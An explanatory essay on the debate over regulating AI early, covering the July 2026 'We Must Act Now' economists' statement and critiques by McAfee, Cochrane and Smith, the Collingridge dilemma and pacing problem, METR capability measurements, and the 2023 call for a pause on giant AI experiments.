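# Arguments for and against regulating AI early

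## What is the dispute over early AI regulation about?

Early regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means the laws and public institutions that governments create before most of AI's effects have appeared. Critics argue that law moves too slowly to keep up with AI, that legislators write it before they know enough, and that it ends up mainly benefiting the companies it regulates. Defenders answer that harms and market power become hard to reverse while everyone waits for proof. Scholars have made similar arguments about other technologies since the 1970s. The debate over AI drew wide attention in July 2026, when a group of economists published a statement titled "We Must Act Now".

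### The statement of July 2026

*We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of 13 July, names four economists as the statement's organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that tests what AI models can do. Korinek was on leave from Virginia to head a programme of economic studies at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*), so he worked for a company that any new rules would bind.

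The text makes three numbered points in four sentences. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The second is that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with risks that include large-scale job displacement and opportunities that include major gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society. Hardly anyone objects to studying the economics, so the dispute is over building these institutions and steering AI. Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, called this "upstream governance" in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

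More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the statement at first. Stanford counted 16 Nobel laureates among them, while Reuters counted 15 in *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. Within the week the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. They range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and include former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also signed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology, signed too and warned against "letting market forces play out", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026).

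Such a mixed group could agree because the organisers kept the wording "tight and vague", as Axios put it. The statement names no policy measure and sets no timetable for one. In *We are driving in the fog*, Lichtenberg (2026) described it as a demand for the means to see clearly, from people who admit that they currently can't, rather than a policy platform. A signatory may want retraining money, a tax change, or a federal agency with the power to refuse a model's release. The long list of names is good evidence that many economists expect AI to bring large changes, but not that they support any particular law.

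John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a laureate who signed, replied to such critics that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a programme for pushing people out of meaningful work, and that redirecting AI therefore has to come first.

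### Six things that people call regulation

Both were arguing about steering, which is only one of the things people call AI regulation. The main types differ in what they require and when they take effect.

| Instrument | What the government does | When it takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Forbids the training of models above some level of capability for a time | Before the model exists |
| Licensing | Requires a regulator's approval before a developer trains or releases a model | Before training or release |
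| Disclosure duties | Makes developers report what they know about a model and its risks | Before and after release |
| Rules for particular uses | Sets conditions on AI in, for example, hiring, lending or medicine | When someone uses the model for that purpose |
| Liability | Lets people who suffer harm sue the developer or the user of the model | After harm |
| Steering | Uses taxes, subsidies, research money or public purchasing to change which kinds of AI companies develop | While companies decide what to build |

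Lawyers call rules that apply before a product is in use *ex ante*, and rules that apply after it causes harm *ex post*. The purest ex ante rule is a pause, which a 2023 open letter called for on the largest AI experiments. The standard ex post rule is liability.

A strong argument against one of these instruments may not apply to another. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against licensing. It reasons that developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate false outputs, so it is unclear how a government office could certify a model as safe. If that is right, it counts heavily against requiring approval before release, but it doesn't weaken the case for liability. If nobody can certify a model in advance, there may be more reason to make someone pay when it does damage.

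Legal objections also depend on the type of policy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers model licensing under the US Constitution and concludes that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but not enough to rule out regulation. A licensing office would also have to comply with administrative law, whereas an ordinary negligence suit over a faulty product needs no new agency.

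Some objections to licensing also apply to milder forms of regulation. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were each technically and institutionally feasible. According to the summary of that work in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before sale, which would take months if not years to set up. It could also burden small developers most. According to the same summary, many of these problems also affect the milder instruments, since somebody has to decide who must report, what they must report, and whether the report is true.

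The AI Disclosures Project (2025) compares AI disclosure with the reports that American companies have had to file with the securities regulator since the years after the 1929 crash. Those reports turn a company's private knowledge into facts that outsiders can check. Someone who opposes a licensing law because the government knows too little about AI therefore has some reason to want disclosure.

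### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is a classic statement of the worry about acting in ignorance. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily while it is young, but do not yet know which harms would justify the change. Once the harms are plain, he argued, control "has become costly and slow".

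*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee smog, leaded petrol or the effects of driving on social life. Today the harms are well known, but cars are hard to change because many other technologies have developed around them and would have to change too. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson stresses the political obstacle. By the time a technology's risks are clear, it has owners, workers and users who will fight to keep it as it is.

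Some technology can plainly be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that none can. Croy objects that knowledge of a technology's effects comes in degrees. Nobody could forecast the effects of the car in 1908, but those of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 because so much about it was already familiar. Parson makes the related point that a new machine may pollute through a known mechanism, so engineers who have never seen the machine can still work out what its exhaust will do.

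Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse than usual because developers revise it so fast, its workings are opaque, it spreads across every sector at once and its failures can cascade. Parson gives this some support by listing AI among the technologies that are hard to govern because one name covers many different things. Rules written around the name are liable to cover the wrong things, which is how researchers easily got round clumsy bans on cloning. But the difficulty varies with the kind of harm. Fraud with an AI-generated voice is still fraud, which police and banks understand. The dilemma is much worse for effects that depend on how whole economies respond, which are the effects that worried the July signatories.

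Collingridge advised governments to choose decisions that are easy to correct and to keep several technical options open, rather than do nothing. Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers on responsible innovation have taken up the advice about correctable decisions but undervalued the advice about keeping options open. Croy replied that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell in a technology's early days how much of it is worth paying for.

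### The pacing problem

A second difficulty is that technology changes faster than law can, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. It would remain even if legislators knew exactly what to do. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) traces it to three causes: inventions combine to produce more inventions, citizens adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and governments have become worse at adapting, which is the only one of the three that a better legislature would fix.

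Email law is a simple example. The US Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, when people dialled in and downloaded messages to their own computers. Under the act, investigators need a judge's warrant for recent messages on a provider's server, but once a message is more than 180 days old they need only a subpoena, which requires no judge's approval. MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can’t Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law* explains that the drafters could not have anticipated cheap cloud storage, and millions of people now keep years of correspondence on machines they do not own. McCutcheon (2024) calls the 180-day cutoff neither principled nor constitutional. According to Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), Congress expected the act to last a decade, perhaps two, before it needed revision. Members have introduced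 bills to repair it in every Congress for 15 years, but as of April 2026 it had still not been fixed.

The example is limited because this law restrains the police more than it restrains companies, and only Congress can amend it, whereas an agency with delegated powers can sometimes rewrite its own rules. Brookings also holds that the law needs selective updates rather than replacement, so much of it has aged fairly well.

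### Three charges and what would prove them

Critics often run their complaints together, but "too slow", "too early" and "captured" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that law is *too slow* is about how long governments take to make and change rules. Statutes like the email law support it, and so would an AI law whose definitions fitted no product on the market by the time it took effect. Law that lags and then catches up would count against it, and Parson finds many examples. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, started cleaning them up afterwards, and caught up much of the way. Parson calls this a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

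To say that a rule comes too early is to claim that regulators don't yet know enough to write it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of new AI rules, offers a usable test in its regulatory comments: a government should act on a demonstrated market failure, with a tool that matches it, and only where the benefits exceed the costs. The claim that a rule came too early would be stronger if the harm it targeted never occurred, or if it missed the harm that did. The claim would be weaker if foreseeable damage became permanent while a government waited. This evidence is hard to interpret because, years later, a rule that prevented a harm looks much like a rule against a harm that was never coming. Only a comparison with places that had no such rule can distinguish the two.

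The third complaint is about regulatory capture, which occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. It usually benefits incumbents, companies already established in the market, because they can afford costs that keep challengers out.

A company's support for a rule proves little here, because its testimony would be the same whether it was sincere or calculating. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. AEI grants that his concern about safety may be genuine, but says that requiring approval before release would still cost a start-up relatively more than it would cost OpenAI. Better evidence would be compliance costs by firm size, the number of new entrants before and after a rule, and where particular clauses came from. The charge would look weak if small developers flourished under a rule, or if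 large ones spent heavily to defeat it.

### Slow law and early law

The claim that government is too slow is in tension with the claim that it is too early to regulate. If a government needs years to turn evidence into law and waits for the evidence before it starts, the law will arrive years after the evidence. As Korinek put it in the Stanford announcement, "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." A reader of *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* argued more bluntly that Congress had done nothing about social media's harms to children in well over a decade and would not act on AI at all if it waited.

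Past court cases give a rough idea of the delay. Brookings counts the time between a police search involving a new technology and the Supreme Court's ruling on it: more than nine years for a thermal imager, over six for a GPS tracker, almost five for a search of a phone, and more than seven for records of a phone's location. The July statement concerns the next ten years, and at those speeds a dispute that arose in 2027 would get its final ruling between about 2032 and 2036. The technology may also change before the Court rules. In 2019, police obtained a warrant for the data of every phone within an area. The case was due before the Court in April 2026, and by the time of the hearing the provider had changed its service so that it could no longer answer such warrants.

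Yet slow lawmaking also makes early mistakes worse, because they take longer to correct. The drafters of the email law wrote it when the technology was young, guessed wrong about storage, and left their successors with that guess for four decades. Acting on thin evidence is less risky when a legislature can correct itself in a year than when it takes forty. This is why the International Center for Law & Economics wants AI rules to carry expiry dates and mandatory reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

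When critics call regulation early, they may mean that nobody knows the harms yet. In that sense, whether a rule is early depends on the harm it addresses, and in February 2026 it could have been late for a rule on scams but early for one on employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that month, found that criminal use of AI for scams and blackmail was well documented, though there were no good figures on how common it was. It found no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

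People who say it is too early to regulate AI may mean that nobody knows how the market will be structured. If a handful of companies end up supplying all the most capable models, a licensing office will have only those companies to oversee. If most people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the office will struggle because nobody can recall such a model after release. An early rule may also influence which market develops. Stanford HAI warns that licensing could consolidate power among a few well-resourced companies. Waiting has a similar risk, since the leading companies may entrench their position without any help from the law.

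Critics may instead mean that regulators are not yet competent. This objection has some merit. When Congress wrote the email law, it had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, but it cut off their funding in 1995. AI developers also have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. But while waiting can produce more evidence of harm, it does not make regulators more competent. Congress has gone three decades without restoring the office. If regulators know too little to write rules, that is a reason to hire engineers for them now, which would be a way to act early without restricting anyone.

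## Why do some economists say it is too early to act?

Some people who refused to sign the July statement have high expectations for AI. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, has worked on the subject with Brynjolfsson for 15 years. The two co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. When Brynjolfsson asked him to sign, McAfee read the text line by line until he reached words he could not accept, then rewrote it. He published the result as *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

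### McAfee's objections

McAfee accepts the opening claim that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and would use a stronger verb than "may". He also rates an economic transformation as "somewhere between likely and certain", because he regards AI as a general-purpose technology, one that most industries can use, as they did electricity. But he does not believe that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. The signatories never gave that date. They wrote of a "vastly shorter time frame" than the Industrial Revolution's, and a transformation that lasted until 2040 would still fit those words, so the two sides may be closer on speed than McAfee's reaction suggests.

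McAfee also objects that the signatories mention risks, such as job losses, before they mention gains in living standards. He thinks this is bad politics at a time when press coverage is hostile and politicians in both parties are turning against AI. He recalls hearing the economist Alan Blinder admit that economists had lost the public debate over free trade, and he fears they will lose the one over technology too. He wanted the signatories to at least acknowledge the usual view in economics that technological progress does more good than harm.

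That view is about totals, so some people could still lose heavily. One of McAfee's readers asked whose living standards would rise. Agrawal made a similar point when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced the statement, saying that AI might raise living standards broadly or severely concentrate wealth, depending on political and economic choices people make now. McAfee's complaint here is about how to keep public support for technology, so someone could agree with all of it and still want a licensing law.

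McAfee objects outright only to the closing words, about building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI". He calls this upstream governance, which means building rules and institutions for a technology before anyone knows its effects. He says it has "more than a whiff of dirigisme", French for state direction of the economy, and is surprised to see that from economists and business leaders. Axios reported that John Cochrane, writing on X, also blamed "preemptive dirigisme" for killing technology in Europe.

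Acting too early and dirigisme, or state direction of industry, are separate charges. A government can act early without directing an industry, for example by paying for better statistics on who is losing work, and it can start directing one long after everyone knows what its products do. The word "steer" makes the charge of dirigisme fair, but "institutions" could mean almost anything, including some that McAfee would welcome.

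McAfee offers three reasons why building them now could be a mistake, each phrased as a "maybe". The first is that AI's effects may be mild, and he notes that the evidence on jobs so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson had already told Fortune (2026) that economists are "flying blind", because some damage doesn't appear in national totals and shows up only when they divide the data by workers' age and by how exposed their tasks are to AI. If he is right, a government that waits for the national unemployment rate to move will notice the problem late. That is a good reason to collect better data, but it doesn't show that the damage will be large.

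Existing institutions may also be able to cope with AI. Agrawal disagrees, saying that today's institutions suit a world in which accurate prediction was scarce, and that AI has ended that scarcity. He names no institution that will fail, so his claim is hard to assess. One possible example is unemployment insurance, which in most American states pays for at most 26 weeks. That suits a worker moving between similar jobs better than one whose whole occupation is shrinking. But the law on fraud may need no change, so McAfee and Agrawal could each be right about different harms.

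McAfee also worries that some interventions will be bad ideas. He cites the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments and wonders how many of its first signatories still think it was wise. Korinek says in the Stanford announcement that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, and that we cannot "improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation". This implies that laws written in a crisis are often bad too. His warning is sensible, but it is a reason to prepare laws early and has little bearing on whether to pass them early.

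### The rewritten statement

McAfee kept the three-part structure and changed the content as follows.

| Subject | "We Must Act Now" | McAfee's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's power over ten years | "May become" radically greater | "Is likely to become" radically greater |
| Gains in living standards | Possible, and listed after the risks | Certain, and listed before the risks |
| Speed | A vastly shorter time than the Industrial Revolution took | Benefits and shocks "might come quickly" |
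| What to study | The economics of AI that transforms the economy | The same |
| What to build | Incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI | "Capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to AI's challenges |

McAfee describes his edits as minor in wording, and most are, but the last row contains the substantive disagreement. He wants governments to be good at responding to harms after they appear, through courts, existing agencies or new law. He leaves developers to decide what kind of AI to build.

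McAfee still asks policymakers to "act now" and to build capabilities before the harms arrive. To respond quickly, a government must already have engineers on its staff, access to data about how people use AI, and legal powers it can use without a new statute. Some of that is upstream governance by McAfee's own definition, unless he means only that existing agencies should hire better people. He does not say which capabilities he has in mind.

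### Cochrane's general case

Cochrane goes further than McAfee. In a July 2026 interview with Ryan Bourne for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he doubted that anyone needs to call for more research, since economists are already publishing many papers on AI and are, in his view, very bad at understanding entirely new technologies. He too hopes that AI will be a defining technology of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s, but he objects to how the signatories argue for intervening.

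Like the International Center for Law & Economics, Cochrane wants governments to act only on a demonstrated market failure that a rule could fix. A market failure is a case in which people's voluntary dealings leave society worse off than it could be. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke harms neighbours who neither buy from it nor work there. Cochrane told Bourne that economics starts from a presumption that markets work, and that anyone who wants to regulate should also think about how regulators might fail. He complains that the signatories identified no market failure and said only that AI might have large effects.

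That is true of their four sentences, but some harms pass the test more easily than others. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is like the factory's neighbours, because it had no part in the deal between the criminal and the model's developer. Job losses are a harder case, because most economists would say that replacing a worker with a cheaper method is a normal part of how markets work, even when the result is painful. Cochrane's test is therefore a stronger objection to the part of the statement about jobs than to the rest. He ranks cybersecurity above jobs as a worry, and unknown dangers above both, but he would not regulate any of them in advance.

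Cochrane had set out the broader argument in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", an essay for a collection on AI and democracy. The collection came from Brynjolfsson's own lab, according to Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024). Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes long passages of the essay. Cochrane writes that nobody, from movable type to Twitter, has ever foreseen what a new technology would do to society and politics. Historians still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution helped or hindered democracy. People learned about the dangers of looms, cars and aircraft by using them, and wrote rules as they went along. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

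Nobody could have written that book in 1910, but few people propose an equivalent for AI. A regulator in 1910 might have asked only that manufacturers report crashes. Cochrane's example is a strong argument against detailed technical standards but a much weaker one against a duty to report, which would have produced some of the experience he wants governments to learn from.

Sooran condenses Cochrane's essay into a "law" that the best policy is to leave a new technology unregulated until people have enough experience to understand its full impact. Taken literally, that rule would forbid regulation for ever, since Cochrane says scholars still do not understand the full impact of the steam engine. Cochrane himself is more careful, and would let governments act once they have a concrete understanding of a particular problem. But he adds that there has "always been time to learn", and Korinek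 denies that this is true of AI.

Acemoglu has written that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them has unforeseen consequences, and that governments should therefore pay more attention to disruptive innovation. Cochrane replies, in the conclusion of his essay in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that if nobody can foresee the consequences, regulators can't either. He wants government to remain one "of rights, not of permissions", and argues that regulators will do better to enforce the law, protect competition and fix problems as they occur.

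This is a good reply to a regulator who claims to know where AI is heading, but it also applies to Cochrane. He ends the essay by telling readers to relax because "it's going to be great", which is itself a forecast of how a new technology will affect society. If forecasting is as hopeless as he says, ignorance is no more a reason for his optimism than for Acemoglu's concern.

Cochrane's most specific prediction is that officials would use licensing to censor chatbots. In the Cato interview, Bourne pointed out that at least two signatories favour licensing the most capable models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Cochrane replied that chatbots are a means of communication, since they pass on what some people know to others. He expects an official who could block a chatbot to first ask it who really won the 2020 election, or what happened at Tiananmen Square,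 then refuse approval if the answer displeases the government. He says China already controls its models this way.

The 2024 essay supports this with *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Cochrane treats it as proof that officials used the threat of regulation to censor, but the Supreme Court had dismissed the case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Still, the danger he describes is real for any licence that depends on what a model tells its users about politics. A licence that depended only on whether a model can help someone break into a power station would give officials less opportunity to censor, and American courts could strike down a refusal that punished political speech. But "safety" is a vague term, and a regulator might broaden its meaning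 over time. Anyone who proposes licensing needs to explain how the law would prevent this. The objection applies much less to reporting duties, and hardly at all to hiring staff.

### Smith's objection to a call without a policy

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, posted on 15 July, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) opens with what he calls the politician's fallacy: something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done. He said he could not tell which policies he would be recommending by signing, an objection that has little to do with whether early rules are wise. The organisers might later publish a second statement with specific proposals, and he argued that few people would check who had signed which one, so his name would lend support to policies he had never seen. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished the post, called the objection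 "a very fair point".

Smith thinks he can guess one of the policies. Acemoglu says he helped revise the statement before he would sign it, and that he agrees wholeheartedly with its ending about steering AI. Smith considers steering a bad idea, but he does not oppose all early action. He regards AI as a severe security threat that governments must deal with, and says he would consider signing a statement with specific policies.

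The organisers could answer that a short text has to come before a detailed one, and that Cowen, Krugman and Acemoglu would never agree on a second list. That makes the joint programme Smith fears less likely, but a politician could still cite 2,000 names in support of a bill that most of those people would dislike. McAfee's version has the same problem, because "capabilities needed to respond" could describe a new statistical office or an agency with emergency powers to shut down a data centre. Someone who took Smith's objection seriously would have to decline to sign either text.

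### Would there be time to respond later?

McAfee wants governments to respond quickly, and Cochrane told Bourne that "you have to wait and see". Both approaches depend on somebody acting soon after a problem appears. One of McAfee's readers granted that upstream governance might "freeze the wrong future", but thought it riskier to assume that institutions can catch up with a system that moves faster than they can legislate. Congress's record on social media and email partly supports this view. The argument also depends on how fast AI moves, which METR, the testing group where Cunningham works, has measured.

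METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than the person.

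In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. These numbers depend on the choice of tasks, since an older set gave about 5.4 months for the same period. But the differences matter little given the pace of legislation. Over a two-year Congress, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold if it doubled every 3.6 months, and almost fiftyfold if it doubled every 4.3 months.

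METR also studied whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. They saw nothing that would clearly slow progress in the following 12 months, but said they had little confidence in that conclusion. They gave almost no weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

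Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Critics described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This dependence is awkward for anyone who wants governments to wait for evidence, because the companies own the best evidence on the pace of AI and decide how much of it to release.

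Tests also differ from ordinary work. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the tests with records from inside two AI companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one, on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that the length of task agents could handle in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied.

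Even the slower growth in AI's ability to do real work is fast compared with the pace of legislation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success remained uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The gains took seven months, and Congress has seldom written and passed a major technology law in that time.

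None of these figures measures an effect on the economy. Cochrane expects productivity to rise slowly because companies have to reorganise their work before a better model changes how many people they employ. If he is right, Congress may have years between the first clear signs of harm and the worst of it. Congress would have far less time to respond to harms that need no reorganisation, such as a cyberattack that a criminal could carry out with a new model on the day of its release.

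The pace also creates a problem for those who want detailed rules now. A statute that named a particular level of capability in March 2026 might have described an ordinary product by the following winter. The measurements therefore support McAfee's preference for a government that can respond to harms over one that tries to write every rule in advance. They don't show that Congress can respond quickly enough. If it can't, some agency must have the staff and legal authority to act, and Congress would have to grant that authority before the harm occurs. McAfee could accept such an agency and still oppose letting it approve models or choose what kinds of AI get built.

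### Which claims can anyone check?

Several of McAfee's claims are predictions. He says that AI is likely to become radically more powerful, and METR's figures already support this. His doubt about an unprecedented transformation by 2030 can also be tested, once someone chooses a measure such as economic growth. Bourne observed that technologists talk of annual growth jumping from 2.5% to between 10% and 20%, while many economists would call an extra half a percentage point a big effect. Cochrane puts long-run American growth at between 2% and 3.5% a year. If growth is still in that range in 2030, McAfee will have been right about the speed. His claim that AI "will" bring major gains in living standards has no date, so it could be a long time before anyone can judge it.

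Researchers could also study whether existing institutions are enough, but they would need to do so separately for each harm. They could look at how long courts and agencies took to stop a practice, how many victims received compensation, and whether the damage became permanent in the meantime.

McAfee's three "maybes" are harder to test, because each claims only that something is possible. AI's effects may be mild, institutions may cope, and interventions may be foolish. But it is equally true that the effects may be severe, institutions may fail, and some interventions may work. McAfee's possibilities are a reason to wait only for someone who already thinks that people who want new rules must prove their case. Korinek's warning that AI "may" leave only a few years to adapt has a similar weakness, since it justifies new institutions only if those who would rather wait must prove that waiting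 is safe.

Cochrane states his presumption openly and defends it on the grounds that forecasters have a poor record and regulated industries tend to capture their regulators. Both are historical claims that evidence can strengthen or weaken. McAfee writes that AI does not "yet" require people to turn away from permissionless innovation, under which companies release new technology without prior approval and society deals with harms as they appear. The "yet" implies that something could change his mind, but he doesn't say what. Until he names a rate of job loss or a kind of accident that would be enough, nobody can tell whether it is time to regulate.

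## Would the 2023 pause have been a mistake?

McAfee's only example of a bad intervention is the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the largest AI models. No laboratory or government adopted the pause, so nobody can cite damage it did. Whether it would have been a mistake depends on what would have been lost in six months without bigger models and what people would have done with the time.

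### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

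During the pause, companies could have kept selling their existing models and building smaller ones. Labs and outside experts would have written shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers would have helped governments set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. These government measures are upstream governance in McAfee's sense. Hardly any of them depend on a pause, so someone can reject the pause and still support them.

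The most demanding sentence in the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" had no time limit. It said that labs should develop powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects "will be positive" and the risks "will be manageable".

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories first saw the letter when they were asked to sign it. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign, so the heads of the labs that mattered most had not agreed to pause.

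Counts of the letter's signatures vary widely. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the number above 50,000 less than two months after the letter was published. The introduction to a *Debate series* on pausing AI gave 30,000 that September. A copy of the letter's web page in the Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* showed 33,705 on 23 February 2026, and the page itself showed 31,810 at some point after 24 March 2026. The 50,000 figure may include unchecked names, since the institute admitted that some people had maliciously added others to the list.

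### What the signatories expected

Many of the early signatories did not expect a pause. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their paper for a course at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories in spring 2023, of whom 37 replied and 21 gave interviews. The paper gives no exact number, but reports that "almost none" signed with much hope of a pause and that nobody interviewed was strongly confident that it was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory would "actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".

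Some signed to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and many worried more about disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may be unusually thoughtful or keen to explain themselves. But in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said he had never expected an immediate pause either. His main aim was to make it respectable to ask whether AI should slow down.

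Many people signed the 2023 letter without supporting its specific demand, which is the problem Noah Smith raised about the July 2026 statement. The letter is a better example of that problem than of experts who were sure of a policy and got it wrong. A government that acted on the demand would have imposed a moratorium that few of the signatories had thought through.

### Could anyone have checked?

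Kahn noted at the time that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Hassabis later raised the same problem with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, asking who would have stopped apart from the people who signed, and "who would have monitored it?" The passage is from *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and is reproduced in *williamkiely's shortform*.

The institute answered that the computation used to train a model is a fair proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold that few companies could reach. Tegmark added that only a few firms make the necessary chips, and that the data centres housing them use so much electricity that they are visible from space.

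Satellites could have helped monitor a pause by locating data centres, but they cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Monitors would have needed the companies' records, and OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. A short, voluntary pause among a few labs might still have held, since large training runs involve many employees and some of them leak information, but a long one would have been much harder to police. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a worldwide ban would require global institutions powerful enough to risk permanent tyranny.

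### Would rivals have caught up?

Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*, thought China's government and developers were unlikely to join a pause, and preferred that American and European labs build powerful AI first. Hassabis thought a pause would be useless unless the whole world took part, "including China".

The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. Tegmark called the Chinese threat overhyped. He pointed out that the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the US government had, and that the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a company with an uncontrollable machine.

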